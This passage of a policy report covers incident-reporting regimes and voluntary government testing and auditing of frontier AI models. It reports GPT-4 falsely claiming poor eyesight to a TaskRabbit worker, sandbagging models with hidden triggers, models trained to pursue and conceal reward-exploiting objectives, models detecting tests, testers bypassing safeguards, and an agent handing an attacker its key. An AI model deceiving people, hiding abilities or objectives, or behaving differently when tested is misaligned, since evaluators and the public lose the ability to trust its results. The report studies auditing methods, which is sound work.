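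CIRCIA also gives organisations a reason to comply. Regulators may not punish an organisation on the basis of its report alone, people suing it may not use the report as evidence, and the public cannot obtain the report through a freedom of information request. If an organisation does not report, CISA can ask for the information and then subpoena it. CISA can pass subpoenaed information to prosecutors and regulators, so an organisation that waits for a subpoena loses much of this protection.

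These deadlines do not bind anyone until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 that would cover about 316,000 organisations. Many businesses objected that this was far too many and that the rule duplicated other duties. The objection about duplication was reasonable, since the Department of Homeland Security had counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025, moved its target to May 2026, and in February 2026 announced more public meetings. Nuclear plants had a binding rule within a year of Three Mile Island, but that rule covered only a few dozen companies, which the NRC already licensed.

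### How competitors warn each other

An attacker can move from one bank to the next within minutes, but a report to the government may take days to help anyone else. Companies therefore also warn each other through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which industries began to set up after a presidential directive in 1998. Banks founded one of the first, FS-ISAC, in 1999.

If a member bank receives a fraudulent email carrying malicious software, it can send the centre the sender's address and a digital fingerprint of the file. The centre passes these on to other members, anonymously if the bank prefers, so that their computers can block the same attack automatically. Each warning has a colour label that shows how widely it may be shared. Red restricts it to the people who received it directly, and clear means that anyone may publish it.

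Companies used to worry that sharing information about cyberattacks might break competition law or expose them to lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from both risks when they share technical signs of an attack, or ways to stop one, for security purposes, as long as they first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. Regulators may not use what a company shares to punish it. The law does not cover discussions of prices or customers, and it does not protect a company from liability for the weakness that let an attacker in. It expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November, but the first extension lasted less than three months.

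Legal protection does not guarantee that companies will share much information. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, CISA runs a free service that passes technical warnings between computers. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of warnings fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing. Banks share warnings because the same criminals attack all of them and no bank gains customers by keeping information about malicious email to itself. AI developers could exchange technical signs of misuse in the same way, but a warning about a failure in a developer's own model might reveal how the developer trains it.

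### Investigators without a stake

Incident reports mostly contain what the people involved saw and were willing to write down. After a serious accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) conducts its own investigation. Congress created the board in 1967 and passed a law in 1974 making it fully independent of the Department of Transportation, because a board inside the department could hardly criticise the department or its FAA. The president appoints the board's five members with the Senate's approval, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

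Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and recordings. NTSB investigators can enter the site, take away parts, order tests, copy records and compel witnesses to testify. But the board cannot fine anyone, ground an aircraft or change a rule. It publishes a probable cause and makes recommendations, which the transportation secretary must answer within 90 days but need not accept. Courts cannot admit the board's conclusions as evidence in suits for damages, although lawyers can use much of the factual material its staff collect. Separating investigation from enforcement and lawsuits makes it easier for witnesses to cooperate and for the board to criticise the regulator.

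The NTSB has only a few hundred staff, so it lets the manufacturer, the airline and the unions help gather facts. They contribute knowledge the board lacks, but they don't help decide the cause. The board excludes lawyers and insurers. This arrangement came under strain after January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Boeing workers had removed the panel at the factory, and someone had put it back without its four bolts. Boeing could find no record of the work, and that March the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that the company still hadn't named the workers on the door team. Boeing named them soon afterwards. In June, after a Boeing executive discussed unpublished details with journalists, the board cut off the company's access to information from the investigation. In June 2025 the board blamed Boeing's training and oversight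 and said that poor supervision by the FAA had contributed, a finding the FAA would have had to make about itself if it had run the investigation.

In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up a similar body for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and security companies. In 2024 the board reported that avoidable errors by Microsoft had let Chinese hackers read US officials' email. But it had no power to compel evidence, some members worked for companies with an interest in its findings, and no law guaranteed its existence. In January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks.

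### What each design gives up

An early report lets others act, but the person making it may barely understand what happened. A deadline of a few hours works for nuclear plants because the first call is brief, the triggers are specific and corrections are normal. A full explanation takes far longer, and the NTSB commonly needs one to two years. If a company's lawyers expect others to hold every error in an early report against it, they will want to wait until the deadline or argue that the reporting period hasn't started. Reports can also come very late without breaking the rules, because many reporting periods start only when someone notices the problem. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, acid had been eating into the reactor lid for years before workers found the hole.

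Removing names encourages candour, but once NASA has destroyed an original report, nobody can go back to the pilot or find out which airline she worked for. The method also depends on having many possible sources. One pilot is hard to identify among many thousands, but there are so few frontier AI developers that an account of a model escaping from a test might well identify the company even without its name. Protecting the employee who reported it would be more realistic, though that may also be hard if only a few people knew about the escape.

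Immunity can encourage carelessness. The FAA limits this risk by excluding deliberate acts and repeat offenders, and by waiving only the penalty, so the finding of a violation stands. The waiver is also available only to individuals, not airlines. The reasons for forgiving a pilot's honest mistake do not easily apply to a company that saved money by ignoring a known fault. CIRCIA gives companies narrower protection. It shields their reports, but a regulator that learns of an attack in another way can still act.

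Near misses are more common than disasters and easier to discuss, because no one has died and no one is suing. TWA 514 shows that keeping one private can contribute to a fatal crash. But mandatory reporting rules for near misses are hard to write, because people can disagree about how close an event came to disaster. ASRS leaves that judgement to the person reporting, while the NRC tries to define what counts, for instance a fault that could have prevented a safe shutdown. CISA's proposed rule mostly requires reports only after substantial harm, which makes the duty clearer but means that an attack stopped just in time may go unreported.

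### Why more reports can be good news

The FAA warns that people should generally not use ASRS reports to determine trends. Some aviation workers have never heard of the system, others don't bother to report, and people disagree about what is serious enough to report. NASA doesn't check whether the reports are accurate, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 of the 8,846 reports and mechanics filed 260. These counts don't show that maintenance goes wrong less often than flying, because pilots have more to gain from the waiver and many more of them may know about it.

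Changes in the number of reports over time are just as hard to interpret. Reports to ASRS fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and had nearly returned to their 2019 level by 2023. The number of flights explains these changes better than any change in safety. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, in its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, calls a fall in its members' reports an encouraging sign that safety measures are working. It also plans to check that members haven't simply tired of reporting, which would also reduce reports.

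Investigators can occasionally compare incident reports with what happened. In 2022 the FBI secretly gained access to the computers of Hive, a ransomware gang, and could see whom it had attacked. Only about 20% of the victims had reported a problem to law enforcement. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general compared hospitals' internal incident reports with patients' medical records and found that staff had reported only 14% of the cases in which care had harmed a patient. Reporting systems can therefore miss most of the incidents they are meant to record, though these figures don't measure how much pilots or AI developers leave out.

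Surveying a random sample of people is a better way to estimate how often something happens, and the National Academies consider such surveys able to give valid rates for events like bird strikes. NASA tried this between 2001 and 2004, interviewing more than 20,000 pilots. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that reviewers found flaws in how NASA chose the pilots and worded the questions, and concluded that nobody should use the results to measure rates or trends.

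Flight recorders avoid some of these problems because they run whether or not anyone thinks the flight went badly. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the recorded figure. An AI developer's logs could provide a similar check on its staff's reports, but only if the logs cover everywhere the model runs and someone outside the company can read them.

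## Voluntary testing agreements between developers and governments, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 no law required AI developers to let anyone test their models, so outside testing began at the developers' invitation. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR. ARC tested whether the model could earn money, copy itself to new computers and keep running without human help. Its staff connected GPT-4 to a program that let the model run code and plan its next steps. In one trial, with a researcher's help, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model falsely claimed to have poor eyesight.

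ARC concluded from these early experiments that GPT-4 could not yet keep itself running without human help. But ARC could not retrain the model and never received the final version, so its conclusion did not strictly apply to the released model.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised President Biden that outside experts would help test their models before release. The companies also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other. The pledge did not specify who would do the testing, how long testers would have or what a developer should do about a bad result. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledge, says the administration knew at the time that "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough" (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*).

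An executive order followed on 30 October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents some control over industry. It required any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its security for the model's weights and the results of its own safety tests. Probably no model had yet reached that threshold. The order did not give officials access to the model or let them stop a release. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

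### Two institutes and their first tests

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and the US institute became CAISI that June. Neither can force a developer to hand over a model. UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). CAISI still had no permanent legal basis in May 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*).

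Several developers agreed in principle at Bletchley that governments should test models before release. In June 2024 Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the institute shared its results with its US counterpart. That August, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

The two institutes then tested two models together, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn and OpenAI's o1 in December. They measured each model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development and compared them with those of earlier models. On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best earlier model solved 35%. The testers also got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. In both reports, the institutes warned that testing time was limited, so the models might be able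 to do more than the scores showed.

In 2025 CAISI found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and OpenAI fixed them. This is good evidence that voluntary testing can make a product safer, but it was an easy case because OpenAI wanted the faults fixed as much as the government did and could fix them without giving up a release.

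### What an American developer hands over in 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place on classified systems.

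A month later Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that outlines a second voluntary arrangement, this one for models with advanced hacking abilities.

1. A developer asks the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials. The threshold comes from a classified set of hacking tests.
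2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The government must accept appropriate limits on how it uses the model and what it discloses, and must guard against hackers, disloyal staff and theft of the developer's intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The purpose of this early access is partly to help protect critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, before attackers can use a similar model.
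5. The developer decides whether and when to release the model. The order expressly does not authorise any requirement for a licence or advance approval.

The order specifies only "access", which could mean anything from an ordinary chat window to the model's weights. It also sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply. The lobbying firm BGR's briefing *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had objected.

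Officials had 60 days to work out the framework's details and met the deadline. But the White House would not disclose what they had written, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, but the reasons are less clear for withholding how long the government gets with a model or whether it receives one without safeguards.

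### An American institute that stopped publishing

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In spring 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns four days after he started, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, has been acting director since then.

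By October the administration had renamed the US AI safety centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, reports that the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. Even if findings aren't softened, outsiders can't use them to check what developers say about their models unless they are published.

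The centre also relies on a private company, Scale AI, which makes tests and training data, for some of its tests. Under a 2025 agreement, developers can have Scale test their models and choose whether to share the results with the government. The partnership's first test, DualChem, came out in October 2026 and has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale keeps the questions secret, but Meta bought almost half of the company in 2025, so Scale is hardly independent of the developers it tests.

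### What UK AISI can test, and who lets it

UK AISI is larger and still publishes. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

UK AISI's funding doesn't guarantee it access to new models. In September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, but that Anthropic had not given the institute Mythos 5.1.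 In October the White House reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). OpenAI later said that UK AISI had also tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, so the institute seems to have kept its access to at least one developer's models.

On 1 December, UK AISI published GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy, a test that simulates the computer network of a company doing sensitive research. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details, and had to gain control of the research systems. UK AISI did not plant a route for the models to find, although designers of such tests often do. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168,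 according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* reports that UK AISI had expected to use the test for months.

The result doesn't show that anyone with a ChatGPT account can break into a well-defended company. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter ones. The simulated network had automatic defences but no security staff to notice an intruder, and one important Windows protection was off. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Publishing these details lets outsiders judge how meaningful the result is, which they can't do with CAISI's unpublished work, but the details weren't public until two weeks after the model's release.

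Government testers can also cause harm. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests in August after agents in one test acted against real people, and resumed most of its work around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### How developers describe outside testing

Private evaluators work under contracts, and OpenAI has published parts of its contracts with them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides outside assessment into three kinds. In an independent evaluation, an organisation such as METR or SecureBio (a specialist in biological risks) tests an early checkpoint with its own methods. In a methodology review, outsiders examine how OpenAI ran a test. In expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their own field and score how much it would help a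 novice.

OpenAI planned to publish the weights of its gpt-oss model, which would let anyone retrain it for harm. OpenAI first retrained the model this way itself to see how dangerous it might become. Few outsiders had the computers or skill to repeat that work, so outside reviewers did a methodology review instead, spending several weeks examining the method and results. OpenAI changed its training in response and recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others.

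OpenAI has given independent assessors models with fewer safeguards and has given some organisations the models' reasoning text. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements. OpenAI says it reviews their publications to protect secrets and correct errors, but its published contract terms require written approval before an assessor publishes and don't list the grounds for refusal. The terms also make the contract itself and everything an unreleased model produces confidential. Some of the terms loosen after release, when researchers can publish results from the public version, but by then people are already using the model.

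The Frontier Model Forum is more specific about how to check a company's tests. Outsiders can rerun them, concentrating on surprising results and those just below a danger threshold. This sometimes reveals scoring mistakes or results that change with slight differences in a question's wording. Reviewing a test's design takes fewer resources but can't catch errors in how staff ran it. Outsiders can also examine the company's whole argument that a model is safe, from evidence to conclusion, for weak steps and unstated assumptions. The Forum thinks limited checks may be enough for models far from a danger threshold. That is reasonable if the developer has measured the distance correctly, but outsiders would want to check that measurement too.

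### What developers tell each other

In June and July 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more questions but also made more mistakes. Each company could use tests that the other had not designed its models to pass.

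A competitor has the skill to find faults and, unlike a hired evaluator, doesn't depend on the developer for income. But it may be lenient if the developer is testing the competitor's models at the same time. In this exchange, neither company examined the other's unreleased models or internal records, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

Developers also exchange information privately. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in models and safeguards, threats from attackers, and worrying new capabilities. The arrangement resembles the centres through which banks warn each other about hackers. Outsiders can't tell how often one developer warns another about a failure in its own model.

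### The case for voluntary access, and its weaknesses

Voluntary agreements can be made quickly. The British and American institutes were testing unreleased models together within about a year of their founding, which is much less time than CISA has spent on its cyber incident rule. NIST says it wrote the 2026 agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with the technology. A law that prescribed particular tests might have kept requiring the Zero Energy test for years after models began passing it every time.

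Developers may also share more with a tester that cannot punish them, as pilots do when they report safety problems to NASA. Some have given governments versions of their models without safeguards, which a company's lawyers would be more nervous about giving to a regulator. Governments also have knowledge that private evaluators lack. An official who knows how a weapon works can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build it, without telling the developer which part of the answer was right. Developers can't easily do this themselves because much of the necessary information is secret.

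The weaknesses of voluntary agreements mostly come from the developer's control over access. Testers who get only a few days, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, may miss an ability that a patient attacker would find. They also have no right to test the model again. CAISI's agreements allow testing after release, but a developer can stop cooperating at any time. The EU AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers to demand access to a model.

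Developers also do not have to act on what testers find. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to fix the faults in ChatGPT Agent, but it would have much weaker reasons to delay a profitable model because an evaluator thought it might help with biological weapons. Governments could require developers to respond to findings while leaving release decisions to them, as US law requires a response to the NTSB's recommendations. OpenAI did much the same voluntarily for gpt-oss, so developers would struggle to argue that such a requirement is impractical.

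Developers may also find it hard to refuse government requests. In 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreigners, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI while fighting the government in court. A company in that position may give officials more access than it wants, and may also withhold a model from the British if the US government asks.

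## What auditors can find with different kinds of access: experiments from 2024 to 2026

Developers decide how much access outside testers get, which limits what the testers can find. Since 2024, researchers have tried to work out how much difference deeper access makes, mostly by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to look for it.

### The case against black-box audits

As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading commercial models had seen little beyond inputs and outputs. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues argued that such tests are too weak for a rigorous audit.

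Auditors who can only query a model can't test every possible input, because there are far too many. They have to pick the questions that seem relevant, so they can miss a failure that only an unusual input sets off. If a product refuses a dangerous request, they can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. Asking the model for its reasons isn't a reliable way to find out, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

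Auditors who have a model's weights can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output. They can then have a program use those calculations to find inputs that make the model fail, instead of guessing. These inputs often look like gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to try. Auditors can also disturb the model's internal activity directly, or retrain it on a few examples to see whether dangerous knowledge that safety training seemed to remove comes back. Partial access also helps. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can see the probabilities behind a model's words can estimate directly how often it would give a certain answer, instead of asking the same question many times.

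Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, she can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but only in conversations she thinks to try. With white-box access, she can train a simple program to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program fails, Casper and colleagues would count that as stronger evidence than black-box tests that the model doesn't pander in this way. It wouldn't be proof, because the model might represent the user's politics in a form the program can't read.

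Casper and colleagues surveyed earlier research and acknowledged that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit, because it shows how the actual system behaves, works on any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, since black-box testing can be necessary without being sufficient. Neither paper compared auditors with different access to measure how many more faults they find when they can see a model's internals.

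### A search for a planted objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, ran an auditing game in 2025 that came closer to measuring what auditors can find. They trained a language model on invented documents about faults in reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. One document might claim that the graders gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these faults, and it also began to exploit others that it had only read about in the documents. Further training taught it not to reveal that its objective was to exploit these faults.

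Four teams looked for the model's objective without knowing what it was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, wrote prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to label.

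This fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but it is weak evidence for the value of access to weights in particular. Only one team worked without the weights, and it also lacked the training data. The data may have mattered more, because it contained documents describing the faults the model had learned to exploit. If a model picked up a bad objective by accident, its developer's records would probably not contain such documents.

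### UK AISI's test of hidden abilities

A model sandbags when it performs worse on a test than it could. If evaluators don't notice, a developer may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards because its scores made it look harmless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game that UK AISI ran with researchers from Anthropic and the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI.

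One team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on some tests unless a hidden trigger appeared in the input. The other three were honest, though two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning. A second team of three or four people received the weights and test results of all five and had to identify the sandbaggers. For 160 person-hours, they could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. For another 80 hours, they could also retrain the models on up to 16 correct answers to test questions. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

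| Model | What it was | Estimate before retraining | Estimate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team's judgement of a model counted as correct if it gave a sandbagger at least a 90% chance of sandbagging, or an honest model at most 50%. It judged one of the five models correctly before retraining and two afterwards, which is worse than guessing. Before retraining, it also wrote that Cedar was the only one of the five that anyone should deploy.

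The team had relied mostly on transcripts and prompts. Cedar's deliberate errors looked like the ordinary mistakes of a smaller model, and the honest models' odd habits looked suspicious. The team also had a probe, a simple program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers on many tests, but it also flagged harmless double negatives, so the team didn't trust it enough to act on it. Although the team had the weights from the start, it gained little from them until it could retrain the models.

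Retraining exposed Cedar after a single correct answer. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking test, the only one on which Oak was underperforming. When the researchers tried it later, Oak's full ability returned. But retraining sometimes improved the honest models too, so a better score afterwards doesn't prove that a model was hiding ability.

An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need that proof, because they can retrain every model and use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this for now. The method requires correct answers to questions from the same test, since training on other tests didn't work. These are easy to get for multiple-choice science questions but much harder to get for open-ended tasks such as designing a new attack.

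### Fifty-six models with hidden habits

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or praising only Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour using either invented documents about it or example conversations, and trained the models not to confess using either a milder or a stronger method.

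The auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. Another AI model counted the investigation as a success if any of the ten was right.

The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tools were black-box. In one, a helper model wrote many varied openings and the target model continued them as plain text, outside its usual chat format. Success rose to 58% with this tool, and to 53% and 52% with two similar ones. White-box tools did worse. They raised the average from 40% to 47% on the models easiest to audit, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models with the stronger training against confession. Success fell to 22% with a tool that adjusted the target's internal activity to make it more honest, because the models produced false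 confessions and the auditor wasted time on them.

These results partly reflect how the auditor used its tools, so they are weaker evidence against Casper and colleagues' argument than they look. When the auditor had to operate the plain-text completion tool itself, it never tried it two-thirds of the time. It also had trouble turning clues into the right hypothesis. With sparse autoencoders, it saw patterns related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but still asked generic questions about puzzles. The same tool helped a lot in other cases. On one model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, it raised the auditor's success from one run in 16 to eight, although two of the black-box tools reached 15. A more capable auditor might get more out of white-box access.

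The winning "black-box" tools also require more access than chatbot users normally have. They involve turning off the model's chat format or writing the beginning of its answer. An auditor might therefore need special permission from the developer to use them, but wouldn't need the model's weights.

No tool did well on every kind of model. When the researchers planted the behaviour with example conversations and used the stronger training against confession, the tools' average success rate was 22%, and none beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their models is most like a model with a real flaw, so the headline figure of 58% may be too optimistic.

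The scoring was lenient as well, because an auditor could list nine nonexistent faults and still succeed if the tenth was real. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a more direct check for false alarms. An auditor read up to 50 answers from a model and either described its hidden quirk or concluded that it had none. When the model was a Llama with no planted quirk, the auditor correctly concluded this in only 49% or 53% of trials, depending on the model's instructions. When the instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor rarely concluded that it had no quirk.

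Even correct detections were often too vague to be of much use to a regulator. For example, when a model withheld information from users who might harm animals, the auditor typically noticed the model's concern for animals but not that it was withholding information.

### When a model recognises a test

If a model answers 1,000 test questions without a failure, a statistician would normally conclude, with 95% confidence, that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of similar cases. But if the model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently, the answers show only how it behaves in tests, and another 10,000 questions of the same kind wouldn't change that.

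Apollo Research reported in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often detected when it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A model that detects a test may behave just as well outside it, but black-box testers can't easily check whether it does.

Auditors can make their tests more realistic, but a model might still notice something artificial. If they can read the model's reasoning text, they can look for remarks about being tested, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in that text. With white-box access, they can also adjust the model's internal activity. In a 2025 experiment by Tim Hua and colleagues, a model learned to write code in a particular style only when it believed it was being tested. By adjusting its internal activity, the researchers made it behave during tests as it did in ordinary use. It is less clear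 how well this would work on a model that had developed such a habit on its own.

Auditors can also examine logs of what the model did while employees used it for real work. This avoids the artificial setting, but it requires access to the company, and the logs cover only situations that happened to arise.

### What a clean result is worth

The researchers could score these games because they had planted the faults themselves. Planting may make a fault easier to find, since narrow retraining can leave clear traces in a model's internal activity. But it can also make a fault harder to find. UK AISI's sandbagging models had learned to underperform without reasoning about it, so their reasoning text contained no plan for a tester to catch. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at four companies, with no planted faults. This is closer to a real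 audit, but there is no way to count the faults METR missed.

The experiments were also small. One team played UK AISI's game, and it examined only ten models, including those in a trial round. Both sandbaggers in the main game were based on the same Llama model, as were all the models in the main AuditBench results. A regulator therefore can't use the detection rates to estimate how often an audit of a frontier model would succeed.

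A rough calculation shows how little a clean audit can prove. If 100 of 1,000 models have a serious hidden flaw, an audit that catches 58% of flaws and never raises a false alarm would pass 942 models, including 42 flawed ones. The chance that a model has a flaw would therefore fall from 10% before the audit to about 4.5% after it passes. If the audit caught only 22% of flaws, the chance would fall only to about 8%. A confirmed flaw is a definite finding, but when auditors find nothing, they need to report what access they had and how well their methods find known flaws so that readers can judge the result.

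### Thieves, leaks and secret tests

Developers have good reasons to be careful with access. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and its full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. According to Bucknall and colleagues, even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal something about its internal structure.

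Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because developers constantly hire one another's staff, who take their knowledge with them. That is a fair point about trade secrets, but an evaluator with poor security can still give criminals another way in.

In February, METR (2026) described its own defences, which included advice from outside experts and security audits at least once a year. The following month an attacker stole one of its keys to public AI models. A researcher had set up a dashboard for running AI agents on a personal cloud machine, and a bug in its AI-written code silently switched off the login check. According to METR (2026), which disclosed the theft at the end of August, the attacker asked an agent for its key and got it. Over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR. METR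 was slow to notice because its normal work also uses models heavily and the key had no spending limit.

In May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to gain access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its public systems and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public site for reading test transcripts made unpublished data accessible, including some sensitive model output that METR had put in the database by mistake. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it.

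METR and its security consultants believe that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public sites from its internal systems. Its openness about the incidents is useful to other evaluators, though several AI companies saw the post before publication and METR changed some wording in response. Both incidents came from ordinary mistakes at an organisation that had taken security seriously, and smaller evaluators may well have weaker defences.

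Evaluators also have secrets, including held-out test questions that a developer could train its models on if it saw them. Questions about weapons or hacking may also contain information that a government wants to protect. Bucknall and colleagues call it a mutual privacy problem when each side needs to know something the other wants to hide.

Proving which model an evaluator tested is a simple case. A developer could give evaluators a more cautious version than the one it sells, but it may not want to describe how the versions differ. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, so that evaluators and customers could check that they had the same model without learning how it worked. Secret test questions are harder to protect, because evaluators usually have to send them to the developer's computers to run the test.

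### RUSI's tiers and safeguards

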